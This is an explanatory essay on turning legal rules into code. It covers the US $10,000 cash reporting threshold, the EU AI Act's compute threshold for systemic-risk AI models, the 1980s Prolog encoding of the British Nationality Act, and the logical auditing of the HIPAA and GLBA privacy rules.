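The latest official figures are in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) and the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026). Financial institutions filed more than four cash reports for every suspicious activity report, but suspicious activity reports started far more tax investigations.

| | Cash reports | Suspicious activity reports |
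|---|---|---|
| Main test for a bank | More than $10,000 in one business day | At least $5,000 and a reason for suspicion |
| Filed in fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Share of IRS criminal investigations that began with a financial report | 9.2% | 89.3% |

A suspicious activity report was about 43 times as likely as a cash report to start an IRS investigation. This is to be expected, because a person has already picked out the suspicious transactions, whereas most cash reports describe a business banking its takings. Cash reports that don't start an investigation can still be useful later. In two-thirds of the investigations that the IRS opened that year, the main subject appeared in at least one cash report, which might lead investigators to an account they didn't know about.

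GAO found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed between 2014 and 2023. This is a rough measure of use, because some agencies search copies on their own systems and opening a batch of reports does not mean that anyone read them. In GAO's survey, 91% of agencies called cash reports important, but an estimated 64% could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead.

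The comparison may undervalue the threshold because some reports of suspicious activity depend on it. Officials from many agencies told GAO that criminals know about the $10,000 rule and change their behaviour to avoid it, which makes them easier to catch in other ways. Between 2019 and 2023, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances a year of suspected structuring, which means splitting up deposits to stay under the threshold. If Congress abolished the threshold, criminals would have no reason to do this, and investigators would lose those reports as well as the cash reports. Judging an encoding of the rule only by the cash reports it produces would miss part of what the rule achieves.

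### A threshold from 1972

The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that the 2023 equivalent was about $72,880. In real terms, the smallest transaction that needs a report today is therefore worth about a seventh of the smallest that needed one in 1972. Nobody decided that the government should learn about these smaller transactions. A program written in 1972 would still match the text perfectly, but it would produce many reports that its authors never considered. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number filed by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

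It is less clear whether those extra reports are a waste. An earlier GAO audit cited FinCEN's estimate that doubling the threshold to $20,000 would have removed 65% of banks' cash reports in 2018. The IRS says that in two-thirds to three-quarters of its recent investigations based solely on a cash report, the main subject had at least one report below $20,000 that combined several transactions. If small reports were much less useful than large ones, that share should be well below 65%. The comparison is rough, because a subject with several reports needs only one small one to be counted, but it gives investigators some grounds for resisting a higher threshold. Inflation can therefore change a rule into one that some people would now choose on purpose.

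The regulation's threshold was still $10,000 in August 2026. The following month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury was considering higher thresholds for both kinds of report and might take account of how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). The length of the relationship could also be set as a number, but somebody would have to decide whether the count restarts when a customer leaves and comes back, or when a business changes owners.

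Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*, reports that the threshold has dropped to $1,000 for certain money services businesses near the Mexican border in Texas and New Mexico. Federal law permits such local orders when the Treasury finds "reasonable grounds" to think extra reports are necessary. Officials therefore apply a standard to set a number, which a program can then apply. The rule is easy to code as long as the threshold is a variable that depends on the place, the date and the type of firm, rather than a fixed 10,000.

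### A number that stands in for "most advanced"

The EU's AI Act uses a number differently. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates these models according to their capabilities. The most capable are called models with systemic risk. Their providers must test the models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

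Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is a standard because someone has to choose which abilities to compare, how to test them and how close to the leading models is close enough. The answer also changes whenever a company releases a better model.

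Article 51 therefore adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total computation used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. More computation has usually produced more capable models, though the relationship is loose. The threshold is also practical because companies plan large training runs well in advance and can estimate the computation before there is a model to test.

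```
if training_operations > 10^25:
    presume high-impact capabilities
    provider must notify the Commission
    if provider contests: refer to the Commission
else:
    no presumption
    the Commission may still designate the model
```

The $10,000 test decides whether a bank must file a report, but neither branch of this program settles whether a model belongs in the class. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting it or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider can argue that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

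The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering criteria listed in an annex to the Act. The criteria include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results, how autonomously it can act and how many people use it. One criterion contains another presumption, that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

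The threshold therefore works much like a burden of proof. Above 10²⁵, the provider has to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, and below it, the Commission has to justify treating the model as dangerous. A company that spent heavily on a training run but got a mediocre model could submit its test results. Officials would then have to judge whether the model poses no systemic risk, which is a broader question than whether its capabilities match those of the best models. A program faithful to the law would calculate whether the presumption applies and leave the rest to officials.

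### What counts as training

A bank can count banknotes, but nobody counts 10²⁵ operations one by one. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total with a formula:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and *D* is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words in the training text. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and another four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

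Suppose that the company first used another model of the same size to write 8 trillion tokens of practice text. Writing text takes only the first two operations per parameter, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities only if writing the practice text counts as part of "training".

The Act answers this case. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start) counts computation used for work intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and gives synthetic data generation as an example. Other cases are less obvious, such as a failed training run that taught the engineers what to avoid, or training a second model to grade the first one's answers. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines help by counting computation if it contributed to the model's capabilities, but deciding what "contributed" requires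 judgement too. The failed run clearly improved the final model in one sense, though none of its calculations went into that model.

The guidelines also allow for uncertainty in the measurement. A provider can use a formula like the one above, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity in use. If 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, run for 29 days at 40% of capacity, they perform about 10²⁵ operations. At 30%, they perform only three-quarters of that. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could then stand for anything from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, so a program that compares it exactly with the 10²⁵ line could still put the model on the wrong side.

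Someone must first decide whether the model is "general-purpose". The Act's definition refers to "significant generality" and a wide range of tasks. The guidelines give a lower, indicative threshold of 10²³ operations for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. But they make exceptions for models with a narrow use, so coding the test again requires a judgement as well as a number. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training used ten times as much computation as the threshold.

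### Getting round the compute threshold

AI companies can stay below a training threshold without making their models much weaker, and some of the ways to do so would be good engineering even without the law. A model can do more of its computation while answering a question, which is not training. A company can also train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it abilities that originally took far more computation to create. A bank customer who splits a deposit usually gains nothing except avoiding a report, so the deposits themselves are some evidence of purpose. But it would be hard to prove that a company made its training more efficient to avoid the Act, because efficiency also saves money.

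To counter evasion, the Act relies mainly on the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. Designation is based on what a model can do, so officials do not have to find out why its developer used less computation. This is probably better than creating an offence like structuring, but officials must notice the model and be able to test it.

Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model, that is, trains it further for its own purposes, generally becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Without such a line, either every small adjustment would create a new provider or none would. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may also cover powerful models that a company never releases to the public.

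### Keeping a threshold up to date

Inflation has made the cash threshold cover more transactions, while technology can make the compute threshold both too broad and too narrow. As companies use more computation for their best models, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations falls further behind the most advanced ones, so the presumption covers models that the definition would exclude. Better training methods also let companies get the same capabilities from fewer operations, so the presumption can miss models that the definition would include. Raising the compute threshold would help with the first problem but make the second worse.

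A legislature could fix the cash threshold with a formula that multiplies $10,000 by the change in consumer prices since 1972, and a program could apply it every January without any new decision by officials. The compute threshold cannot be updated this way because no accepted index measures how much capability a given amount of computation produces, and the relationship differs between tasks such as writing software and translating poetry. The Act instead lets the Commission amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

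An agency with the power to update a number may not use it. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold by regulation and could have changed it the same way at any time. A law enacted on 1 January 2021 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report by January 2022. According to GAO's December 2024 audit, the Treasury had still not issued the report as of July 2024.

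## The British Nationality Act as a program: leaving the vague terms to a person

The programs for the cash and compute thresholds each cover only a few provisions. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes a much larger project, which became the best-known early attempt to run a statute as code. In July and August 1983, Fariba Sadri, a student at Imperial College London, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into about 500 logical rules, without help from a lawyer. By December, about 150 of those rules, on how people acquire citizenship, were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

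The team wanted to know whether the logic behind Prolog, a programming language, could express legislation. They chose this Act partly because it was controversial. It created several new classes of citizenship, and they hoped that spelling out the definitions would clarify the debate. The Act also suited them technically because it was fairly self-contained and had come into force only on 1 January 1983, so there was no case law to take into account. Whether someone is a citizen depends mostly on dates, places of birth and the status of parents.

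### Section 1(1) as a rule

As originally enacted, section 1(1) makes a person born in the United Kingdom after commencement a British citizen if, at the time of the birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or is "settled" there. "After commencement" includes the day of commencement.

Prolog rules have the form "A if B and C", with one conclusion and any number of conditions. The "or" in section 1(1) therefore becomes two rules. In a shortened notation, where X is the child, P a parent and D the date of birth, they are:

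```
citizen(X) if born_in_UK(X, D) and D >= 1 January 1983
              and parent(P, X) and citizen_on(P, D)

citizen(X) if born_in_UK(X, D) and D >= 1 January 1983
              and parent(P, X) and settled_on(P, D)
```

Suppose Asha was born in Leicester on 9 June 1985. Her father was a visiting student, and her mother, a Kenyan citizen, had settled in Britain. Prolog starts from the conclusion that Asha is a citizen and works backwards through the conditions. The first rule fails because neither parent was a British citizen, so Prolog tries the second, which succeeds because her mother had settled in Britain.

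To establish that the mother was settled, the program uses the definition of "settled" in section 50. It keeps replacing defined terms with the terms in their definitions until only undefined conditions remain. It can then look up stored data, do a calculation, or question the user. A user who types "why" sees the rule that prompted the question, and one who types "how" after the result sees the steps that led to it.

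The team was optimistic to count settlement among the Act's concrete, easily understood concepts, because the definition of "settled" uses the phrase "ordinarily resident", which is about as hard to apply as "habitually resident" in the Irish pension. In *The Treatment of Negation in Logic Programs for Representing Legislation* (1989), Robert Kowalski observed that the Act does not define the phrase, apart from a partial definition in section 7. Section 50(5) adds only that people are not ordinarily resident while they are in the country in breach of the immigration laws. Kowalski called this an exception without any rules, and showed how to encode it by adding "and not in breach of the immigration laws" wherever "ordinarily resident" occurs as a condition. If Asha's mother had overstayed her visa, the program would then reject her claim to be settled even if a user had typed that she was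 ordinarily resident.

### How later sections changed earlier rules

The team had to revise Sadri's first version of section 1(1) when it reached section 1(3), which lets some children register as citizens later, while still minors, if they are not citizens "by virtue of" the first two subsections. The program therefore had to record which subsection had made someone a citizen, and when. The team changed the conclusion from "X is a British citizen" to "X acquires British citizenship on date Y by section Z".

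The Act does not state when citizenship under section 1 begins. The team assumed it begins at birth for a child like Asha. They thought the Act implied the same for an abandoned baby, but they chose the day the baby was found because the date of birth might be unknown.

Some later sections were easy to add. Section 48, on children whose parent dies before they are born, needed only a few more rules. Section 47 was harder because parenthood could depend on the date. As the law then stood, a man was the "father" only of his legitimate children, but a child became legitimate if the parents later married, so a man could become a child's father, for the purposes of the Act, when the child was three. The team had to replace "P is a parent of X" with "P is a parent of X on date Y" and change every rule that mentioned parents. Once the program had hundreds of rules, they found it was largely luck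 whether a change was easy or meant restructuring it.

They defended this trial and error by comparing the rules to mathematical axioms. A mathematician can prove that a theorem follows from the axioms but can't prove in the same way that the axioms are right. Likewise, a computer can guarantee that a result follows from the encoded rules, but not that they match the Act. Bae's encoding of Korean company law had the same weakness until he added a transitional provision from outside the main text.

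Encoding a statute also exposes gaps in it, such as the missing date of citizenship. In January 1984 the team showed the program to Home Office officials, some of whom had helped draft the Act, and they discussed using such programs to help draft legislation. Drafters could then close gaps before Parliament votes, when it is much easier to do so.

### "If he is of good character"

The Act leaves phrases such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English" undefined. They occur only at the lowest level of detail, where there are no further definitions for the program to apply. The team's simplest treatment was to assume that a vague condition holds and to state that assumption in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

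This is sound logic. Let *C* stand for all the concrete conditions on one route to citizenship and *V* for the vague one. The Act's rule is "citizen if *C* and *V*". Once the facts establish *C*, "citizen if *V*" follows, whatever *V* turns out to mean. If *C* is false, that route is closed, and no official has to consider the person's character.

A qualified answer also does well on the tests of a faithful encoding, because it leaves open what the Act leaves open and nobody has typed in the answer to the legal question beforehand. But the answer is incomplete, and a reader who overlooks the "if" will mistake it for a yes.

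The program can instead ask the user whether Peter is of good character, as it asks for his date of birth. It then returns a clear result, but the user has decided the difficult part. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), an assessment by a research project on computational law, points out that only courts and tribunals can decide with authority what such concepts mean. A user's answer may not match theirs, and applicants are also likely to judge their own character favourably.

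The example about Peter also leaves out the Secretary of State's discretion. Good character is a requirement for naturalisation, but under section 6 an applicant who satisfies the Secretary of State on every requirement becomes a citizen only if the Secretary of State also thinks fit to grant a certificate. A more accurate output would be "Peter may be granted citizenship, if the Secretary of State is satisfied that he is of good character".

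The team encoded some discretion in this way. Section 3 entitles certain children born abroad to registration if someone applies within twelve months of the birth, and lets the Secretary of State extend the deadline to six years in "special circumstances". The team wrote one rule for the normal period and another for the longer one, which adds the condition that the Secretary of State decides to allow it. For a two-year-old, the first rule fails and the second gives a yes that depends on the Secretary of State's decision, which the program does not predict.

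"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" also discusses adding rules of thumb from earlier cases, such as the rule that a person with a certain criminal record is not of good character. It takes the simpler approach of leaving them out, and notes that such rules are not guaranteed to cover every case. Other researchers have since built systems that reason directly from decided cases.

### Treating what cannot be shown as false

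Statutes often state a general rule and list the exceptions separately. Section 11(1) made certain people British citizens on the day the Act came into force, and section 11(2) excluded some of them. To apply section 11(1), the program must rule out every exclusion, but few people can produce evidence that none applies to them.

Prolog deals with this by negation as failure, in which "not *Q*" holds when every way of showing *Q* has failed. If the program cannot show that section 11(2) excludes someone, it concludes that the person is not excluded. This method treats anything unknown as false, which is reasonable only if the program contains all the relevant facts and law.

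The clause on abandoned babies shows how it can go wrong. Under section 1(2), the law treats a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". A coder might write the part about parents like this:

```
citizen(X) if found_abandoned_in_UK(X)
              and not (no_qualifying_parent(X))
```

The outer "not" works well as negation as failure, because the baby is a citizen unless someone shows that no parent qualified. But if the coder also defines "no qualifying parent" by negation as failure, that condition holds whenever the program cannot find a parent who qualifies. When nobody knows who the parents are, the program concludes that no parent qualified and denies the baby citizenship.

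| What people know about the parents | Result under the Act | Result with negation as failure used twice |
|---|---|---|
| One of them qualifies | Citizen | Citizen |
| Neither of them qualifies | Not a citizen by this clause | Not a citizen by this clause |
| One does not qualify, the other is unknown | Citizen | Not a citizen by this clause |
| Both are unknown | Citizen | Not a citizen by this clause |

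The program gives the wrong answer in the last two rows, and the last row is the typical case Parliament wrote the clause for. Sergot and colleagues fixed this by requiring positive evidence against the baby, so the program had to identify both parents and establish that neither qualified. In principle it could have worked out from the Act who was not a citizen, but there were too many routes to citizenship to check. It asked the user instead, which the team called not entirely satisfactory.

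Negation as failure works here like a burden of proof. This often matches the law, but section 1(2) puts the burden on whoever denies that the baby is a citizen. A coder therefore has to check, for each condition, who loses when evidence is missing.

A missing provision can cause the same kind of error as a missing fact. The Act provides six routes to British citizenship, including adoption, descent and naturalisation. A program that contained only the rules on birth would report that a naturalised citizen was not a citizen. Kowalski explained that negation as failure turns every "if" into "if and only if", whether or not the law should be read that way. It sometimes should, as with section 37(4), which rules out acquiring the status of a Commonwealth citizen or British subject except under the Act. Kowalski proposed that coders declare when they have entered every rule for a term, and that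 the program use negation as failure only for those terms.

The team also noticed a question the drafters seemed not to have anticipated. Suppose a foundling's parents come forward years later, and neither was a citizen or settled when the child was born. The Act made no provision for this, and a court might hesitate to take citizenship away from a ten-year-old who had always had it. The program would run the rule again with the new facts and withdraw its conclusion that the child was a citizen, because someone has now shown the contrary.

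### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who had written a doctoral thesis in computer science before moving to a law school in Belfast, attacked the project in December 1986. In *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming* (Leith, 1986), he disputed that the team had formalised the Act and accused them of having "a muddled view of the legal process". Leith later said the paper was so strident that the journal felt it had to distance itself from it.

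He argued that clear legal rules are products of interpretation. The sources of law support different readings and have unwritten exceptions, so whoever writes "citizen if born in the UK and …" has already chosen one reading. The program then fixes that choice before anyone has argued a case.

Leith (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, added evidence from interviews he and John Morison had conducted with barristers. One licensing barrister said that decided cases had defined "every single word of the statute". Another thought that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Leith found it ludicrous to imagine two opponents waving printouts at a judge, each claiming that the computer had found in their favour. He partly blamed Hart, whose idea of a settled core had encouraged people to think there was something definite to encode.

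The interviews are weak evidence against a settled core, because barristers mostly see cases that people have found worth disputing. A clear case, such as a child born in Leicester to two British citizens, would not reach them. But Leith was right that encoding involves interpretation. The team itself chose a date of citizenship for foundlings, and in the 2025 experiment on the Australian Copyright Act, three experienced coders had few rules in common. Routen and Bench-Capon (1991), in *Hierarchical formalizations*, accepted that formalising a text forces the coder to select one reading. They pointed out that Layman Allen, who had proposed putting statutes into logical form in 1957, wanted exactly this, because drafters often write "if" without making clear whether they mean "if and only if". Choosing a reading is useful when the choice is visible and the person making it has the authority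 to do so, as a Home Office drafter does and a student at Imperial College does not.

Leith's complaint about the logic is less convincing. He objected that the team used counterfactuals to represent legal causation, and gave an ordinary "if … then" rule as his example. But Sergot and colleagues used "counterfactual" to describe phrases in the Act such as "would have done so but for his having died". They worked out what the drafters had meant by each phrase and wrote additional rules for people who had died but had met every other condition. They found this extremely tedious, but the method did not depend on a mistaken theory of "if".

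### Applying definitions and reasoning like a lawyer

The 1986 article had already addressed part of this criticism. Its aim was to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and it expressly left aside the "much more difficult problem of simulating legal reasoning". Routen and Bench-Capon later wrote that they knew of nobody who thought legal reasoning consisted only of deduction. A program derives what follows from the text, which is separate from how its users act on the result.

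This is a fair defence of the article, though members of the group had made bolder claims elsewhere. Leith quotes Kowalski writing in 1980 that first-order predicate logic was the only suitable language for representing information. *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), by Kowalski and Sergot, was more modest. It recommended programs with a single fixed reading of the law for routine administration, but preferred programs containing several conflicting readings for testing draft laws and advising citizens. That concedes a good deal to Leith, since a citizen seeking advice often wants to know whether the law can be read another way.

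In 1987 the group's *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, by Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues, reported that the nationality project had been harder than expected and had relied on improvised solutions. The group acknowledged that small, clearly written Acts like this one might be unusually suited to the method, and turned to Supplementary Benefit, a British welfare payment. Its Act and regulations filled some 600 pages. One provision excluded medical needs from a claimant's "requirements", then allowed regulations to put any of them back. The clerks who decided claims had no formal legal training and used an official manual about as long as the legislation. Nothing guaranteed that the manual agreed with the legislation, so a program that followed the statute could still reach a different decision from the clerks.

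### From Prolog to Catala

Routen and Bench-Capon identified a difficulty that still affects the design of languages for law, which is how to code a rule whose exceptions appear elsewhere in the statute. Under the Housing Act 1985, for example, a tenancy is "secure" if the landlord and the tenant each meet a condition, but another subsection makes this subject to exceptions elsewhere in the Act, such as one for long tenancies. A coder can put all the exceptions into one enormous rule, which may be correct but no longer resembles the Act. It is therefore hard to check and to update when Parliament changes one exception.

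A program based on an expert's shortcut can go out of date even when the law stays the same. One British pension was for people who had reached pensionable age (65 for men and 60 for women) by 5 July 1948. An expert asked in August 1978 might have said it was for men over 95 and women over 90. A program based on that answer would have been wrong within a year, while one based on the statute would have stayed correct.

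Developers at the French research institute Inria designed Catala for legislation. Coders write each piece of code next to the provision it represents and mark which rules are exceptions to which. The program checks the exceptions first and uses the general rule only if none applies. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program stops with an error, whereas Prolog would return whichever answer it found first. If a later law added a second exception to the Irish pension's means test, covering the same money as the one for people who sell an unsuitable home, Catala would report the conflict and leave a person to resolve it.

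Catala keeps negation as failure in a limited form. A yes-or-no condition is false unless a rule makes it true, but a missing input does not count as false, and the program cannot finish a calculation that needs the input. For an abandoned baby, the coder has to provide a way to enter "parents unknown" and write the rules for what follows from it.

A person still has to judge whether a vague term applies. "Good character" would be an input to a Catala program, much as it was a question to the user in 1983. Catala does not produce qualified answers by itself, but a coder can run the program once with "yes" and once with "no". If the results are the same, the vague term makes no difference in that case, and if they differ, an official has to decide whether it applies. Three vague terms take up to eight runs, and ten take up to 1,024.

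Newer projects have used AI to write the rules, but the form of the rules has changed less. In the 2025 work on the Australian Copyright Act, language models translated provisions into a logic that also separates rules from exceptions, and the 2026 study of Dutch planning law tested whether AI could produce decision models like those people had made by hand. Faster translation makes Leith's objection more pressing, because a model's translation can adopt one of two readings of "if" without anyone noticing the other. Having several models or people encode the same section and comparing the results would expose some of these choices.

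The Imperial College design also depends on a statute having few vague conditions. An answer with one condition like "if he is of good character" is useful, but an answer with thirty would leave the user to do most of the work. Researchers have counted the vague conditions in US health privacy law.

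## US health privacy law: counting the conditions a machine cannot check

The HIPAA Privacy Rule, named after the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is a US federal regulation that limits when hospitals, doctors and health insurers may share patient information. Many of its clauses depend on why someone sent the information or what they believed at the time. A program that asked its user about every such term, as the British nationality program could, would ask a great many questions, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University counted how many.

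### Clauses that permit and clauses that deny

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, translated the parts of the Rule that govern sending health information into logic. They found 58 permitting clauses, 7 denying clauses and 19 exceptions, and combined them like this:

```
lawful = (at least one permitting clause is satisfied)
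         and (every denying clause is satisfied)
```

One permitting clause lets a hospital send a patient's records to a doctor for treatment. A denying clause requires the patient's authorisation before anyone uses or discloses psychotherapy notes. If a hospital sends psychotherapy notes to a surgeon without authorisation, it satisfies the permitting clause but still breaks the law.

An exception to a denying clause gives the sender another way to satisfy the clause, so the coder joins the exception to it with "or". For example, a therapist may use their own notes for treatment without authorisation. An exception to a permitting clause adds a requirement, so the coder uses "and". For example, a hospital may report suspected domestic violence, but only if it informs the victim.

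The Rule forbids any disclosure that no clause permits. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA), a financial privacy law that the team also encoded, permits any disclosure it doesn't forbid. A coder who overlooked a permission in the Rule would therefore flag lawful disclosures by hospitals as violations, while one who overlooked a prohibition in GLBA would miss violations by banks.

While encoding the financial law, DeYoung and colleagues also found what they considered a loophole. Under one clause, an outside firm that receives a customer's details from a bank may pass them to a second firm only if the bank could lawfully have done so itself. But the clause covers only firms that received the details directly from a bank, so it does not restrict whom the second firm may pass them to. DeYoung and colleagues encoded the clause as written and separately showed how a broader version would close the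 gap.

### Reporting a suspicious death

Another permitting clause lets a hospital tell the police about a patient's death if it suspects that a crime may have caused it. The team's translation has six conditions, which in plain words are:

```
permitted if (sender is acting as a covered entity)
         and (recipient is acting as a law enforcement official)
         and (the person the information is about has died)
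         and (the information is protected health information)
         and (the purpose is to report the death)
         and (sender believes a crime may have caused the death)
```

A "covered entity" is an organisation or person that the Rule regulates, such as a hospital. Without the last condition, the clause would let hospitals send the police information about anyone who had died.

Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, divide conditions like these into objective ones, which a program can check from records, and subjective ones, which a person must judge. For example, a program can check who was acting as a doctor on a given date from a staff database, and when a message was sent from a log. What a doctor suspected is subjective, because no database records it.

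Purpose is harder to classify. Datta, Blocki and colleagues treat it as subjective in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. Garg and colleagues assume that the sender labels each message with a purpose. A program can read that label, but they still need a person to decide whether the purpose counts as treatment. The type of information raises a similar problem. A program can read a "medications" label, but the label may be wrong, and a doctor's free-text letter may contain much more than its label indicates.

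"Subjective" here means only that a person has to supply the answer, so it covers both doubts about facts and doubts about law. Whether a doctor suspected a crime is a fact, though only the doctor may know it. If she records her suspicion when she calls the police, a program can use that record as evidence. But two people who know everything that happened may still disagree about whether it was "practicable" to consult a patient. An objective condition can also have open texture. A database may list a sleep-coaching company as a health care provider, but someone first had to decide that it was one.

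The meaning of the purpose condition was also unclear. The Rule lets a hospital send information to a public health authority to control disease, but DeYoung and colleagues found nothing in the Rule to show whether the authority must then use the information only for that purpose. A strict reading would protect patients better. But under a strict reading, if a doctor sent a blood sample's details to a laboratory for analysis and forgot to mention billing, the laboratory could not use them to send a bill. A coder has to choose one reading before the program can check what the recipient did.

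### Conditions about the past and the future

Some clauses depend on what happened before a disclosure. A program can check whether the patient had already consented, for example, by searching the log. Other clauses create duties that a hospital must fulfil later. When a patient asks to see their records, the hospital typically has 30 days to respond, so if it hasn't responded by day 10, nobody can yet tell whether it will comply.

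Some future duties have no fixed deadline. Hospitals keep a directory of patients for visitors and callers, and must normally give patients a chance to object to being listed. A hospital can list a patient in a coma without asking, but must offer the chance to object "when it becomes practicable to do so". In the team's translation, the hospital meets this duty if the offer never becomes practicable, or if the hospital makes the offer at some point and could not practicably have made it any earlier. The logic expresses the order of events exactly, but a person still has to judge when a patient waking from a coma was well enough to answer.

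### An audit that leaves questions open

Garg and colleagues designed an algorithm called *reduce* that audits a hospital's log against the encoded law. It replaces each condition that can be decided from the log with "true" or "false" and keeps those whose value is unknown. The result is a shorter policy that contains only what remains to be checked.

They illustrate it with a simplified version of the duty to answer patients. Someone in the records department must send the information as soon as feasible, and within 30 days. Suppose Alice asks for her medical record on day 3 and an auditor runs the program on day 7. The program returns a duty to answer her by day 33. On day 11 Bob from the records department sends her a message, and the auditor runs the program again.

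| Condition | Value after day 11 |
|---|---|
| Alice asked for her record | True |
| Someone in the records department replied within 30 days | True |
| The message contained her medical record | Unknown |
| An earlier reply, on day 3 or day 7, was not feasible | Unknown |

The auditor now has to read the message and find out why Bob did not reply sooner. The program flags days 3 and 7 for checking because the log has no other entries between Alice's request and the reply. If someone later adds an entry for day 5, the program will flag that day too. It also allows for another message before day 33 to satisfy the duty, in case Bob sent the wrong file.

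The program doesn't always need to resolve an unknown condition. If the hospital sent information about a death to a journalist, the clause on telling the police cannot permit it, whatever the hospital suspected. If one permitting clause clearly applies, nobody needs to check the other 57. The program can simplify the remaining conditions using ordinary logic, in which "false and unknown" is false and "true or unknown" is true.

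Garg and colleagues proved that each run finishes, that the shorter policy stays equivalent to the original as more information arrives, and that it includes only conditions that the log left unknown. Proving that each run finishes took some work because many clauses apply to every possible message, of which there are infinitely many. The team required each such clause to name a condition that picks out a finite number of messages, such as those the hospital sent. Of the 84 clauses, 81 already had this form. In the other three, the team treated part of the clause as a single question for a person.

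Keeping unknown conditions separate avoids the mistake Prolog could make about abandoned babies by treating missing information as false. But as with the nationality program, no proof can show that the team read the law correctly, and the log may also be wrong.

The algorithm checks most disclosures after they have happened. DeYoung and colleagues argue that hospitals often need this, because a doctor treating an emergency patient cannot wait for someone to approve access to the records. But an audit cannot undo the harm to privacy when a colleague has read a record out of curiosity. Datta and colleagues suggest that staff could also run the algorithm before sending information, to get a list of the conditions they need to check.

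*Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) describes a working version of the algorithm. Datta and colleagues report that it could handle logs of realistic size, but the logs were simulated, so the tests do not show how long human auditors would take to answer the remaining questions. Their time is likely to be the main cost. In an example from *Audit Mechanisms for Privacy Protection in Healthcare Environments*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, an auditor has $3,000 for each round of checks, and each check costs $100. If staff looked at patients' records 100 times in the period covered by a round, the auditor could investigate only 30 of them. The group therefore developed a second algorithm, which learns from past audits where to look.

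### How much remains for a person

The 84 clauses contain 881 conditions. Garg and colleagues classed 578 of them as subjective, so a program could check the other 303, or 34%, without any changes to how hospitals work. The researchers estimated that modest preparation, such as standard message formats, would let a program check another 402, leaving 176, or 20%, for a person to judge.

The remaining conditions are spread unevenly. With that preparation, the clauses divide as follows:

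| Share of a clause's conditions that a program could check | Number of clauses |
|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but less than 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

Five of the six clauses in the last row consist of a single subjective condition.

The estimate of 402 depends on what the preparation involves. In one of DeYoung and colleagues' examples, from the financial law, a bank has to send its customers a privacy notice every year. Its lawyers can approve one standard notice, making the judgement once instead of thousands of times, and a program can then check that each customer received it. In another example, a hospital gives its information desk access only to the patient directory and restricts the desk to answering directory enquiries. Anyone auditing the desk can then assume that its disclosures were for directory purposes.

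A label that the sender chooses is less reliable. If a nurse looks up a neighbour's test results out of curiosity and selects "treatment" from a menu, the program will accept treatment as the purpose. The logged answer to the legal question then comes from the person with the most reason to give a false one. A hospital that relied on such labels could leave its auditors fewer questions without making its disclosures any more lawful.

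The counts also cover only the parts of the Rule that the team thought it could encode. *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010) omits provisions that do not regulate particular disclosures. One of these puts a hospital in breach if it knew that a recipient of its data had a pattern of violating their agreement. Including such provisions would probably have raised the share of conditions that a person must check.

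The count also weights every condition equally, no matter how often it has to be checked. Hospitals send records for treatment every day but seldom report suspicious deaths, so one subjective condition in the treatment clause could create more work than fifty in rarely used clauses. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that they would need data from real hospitals to account for this.

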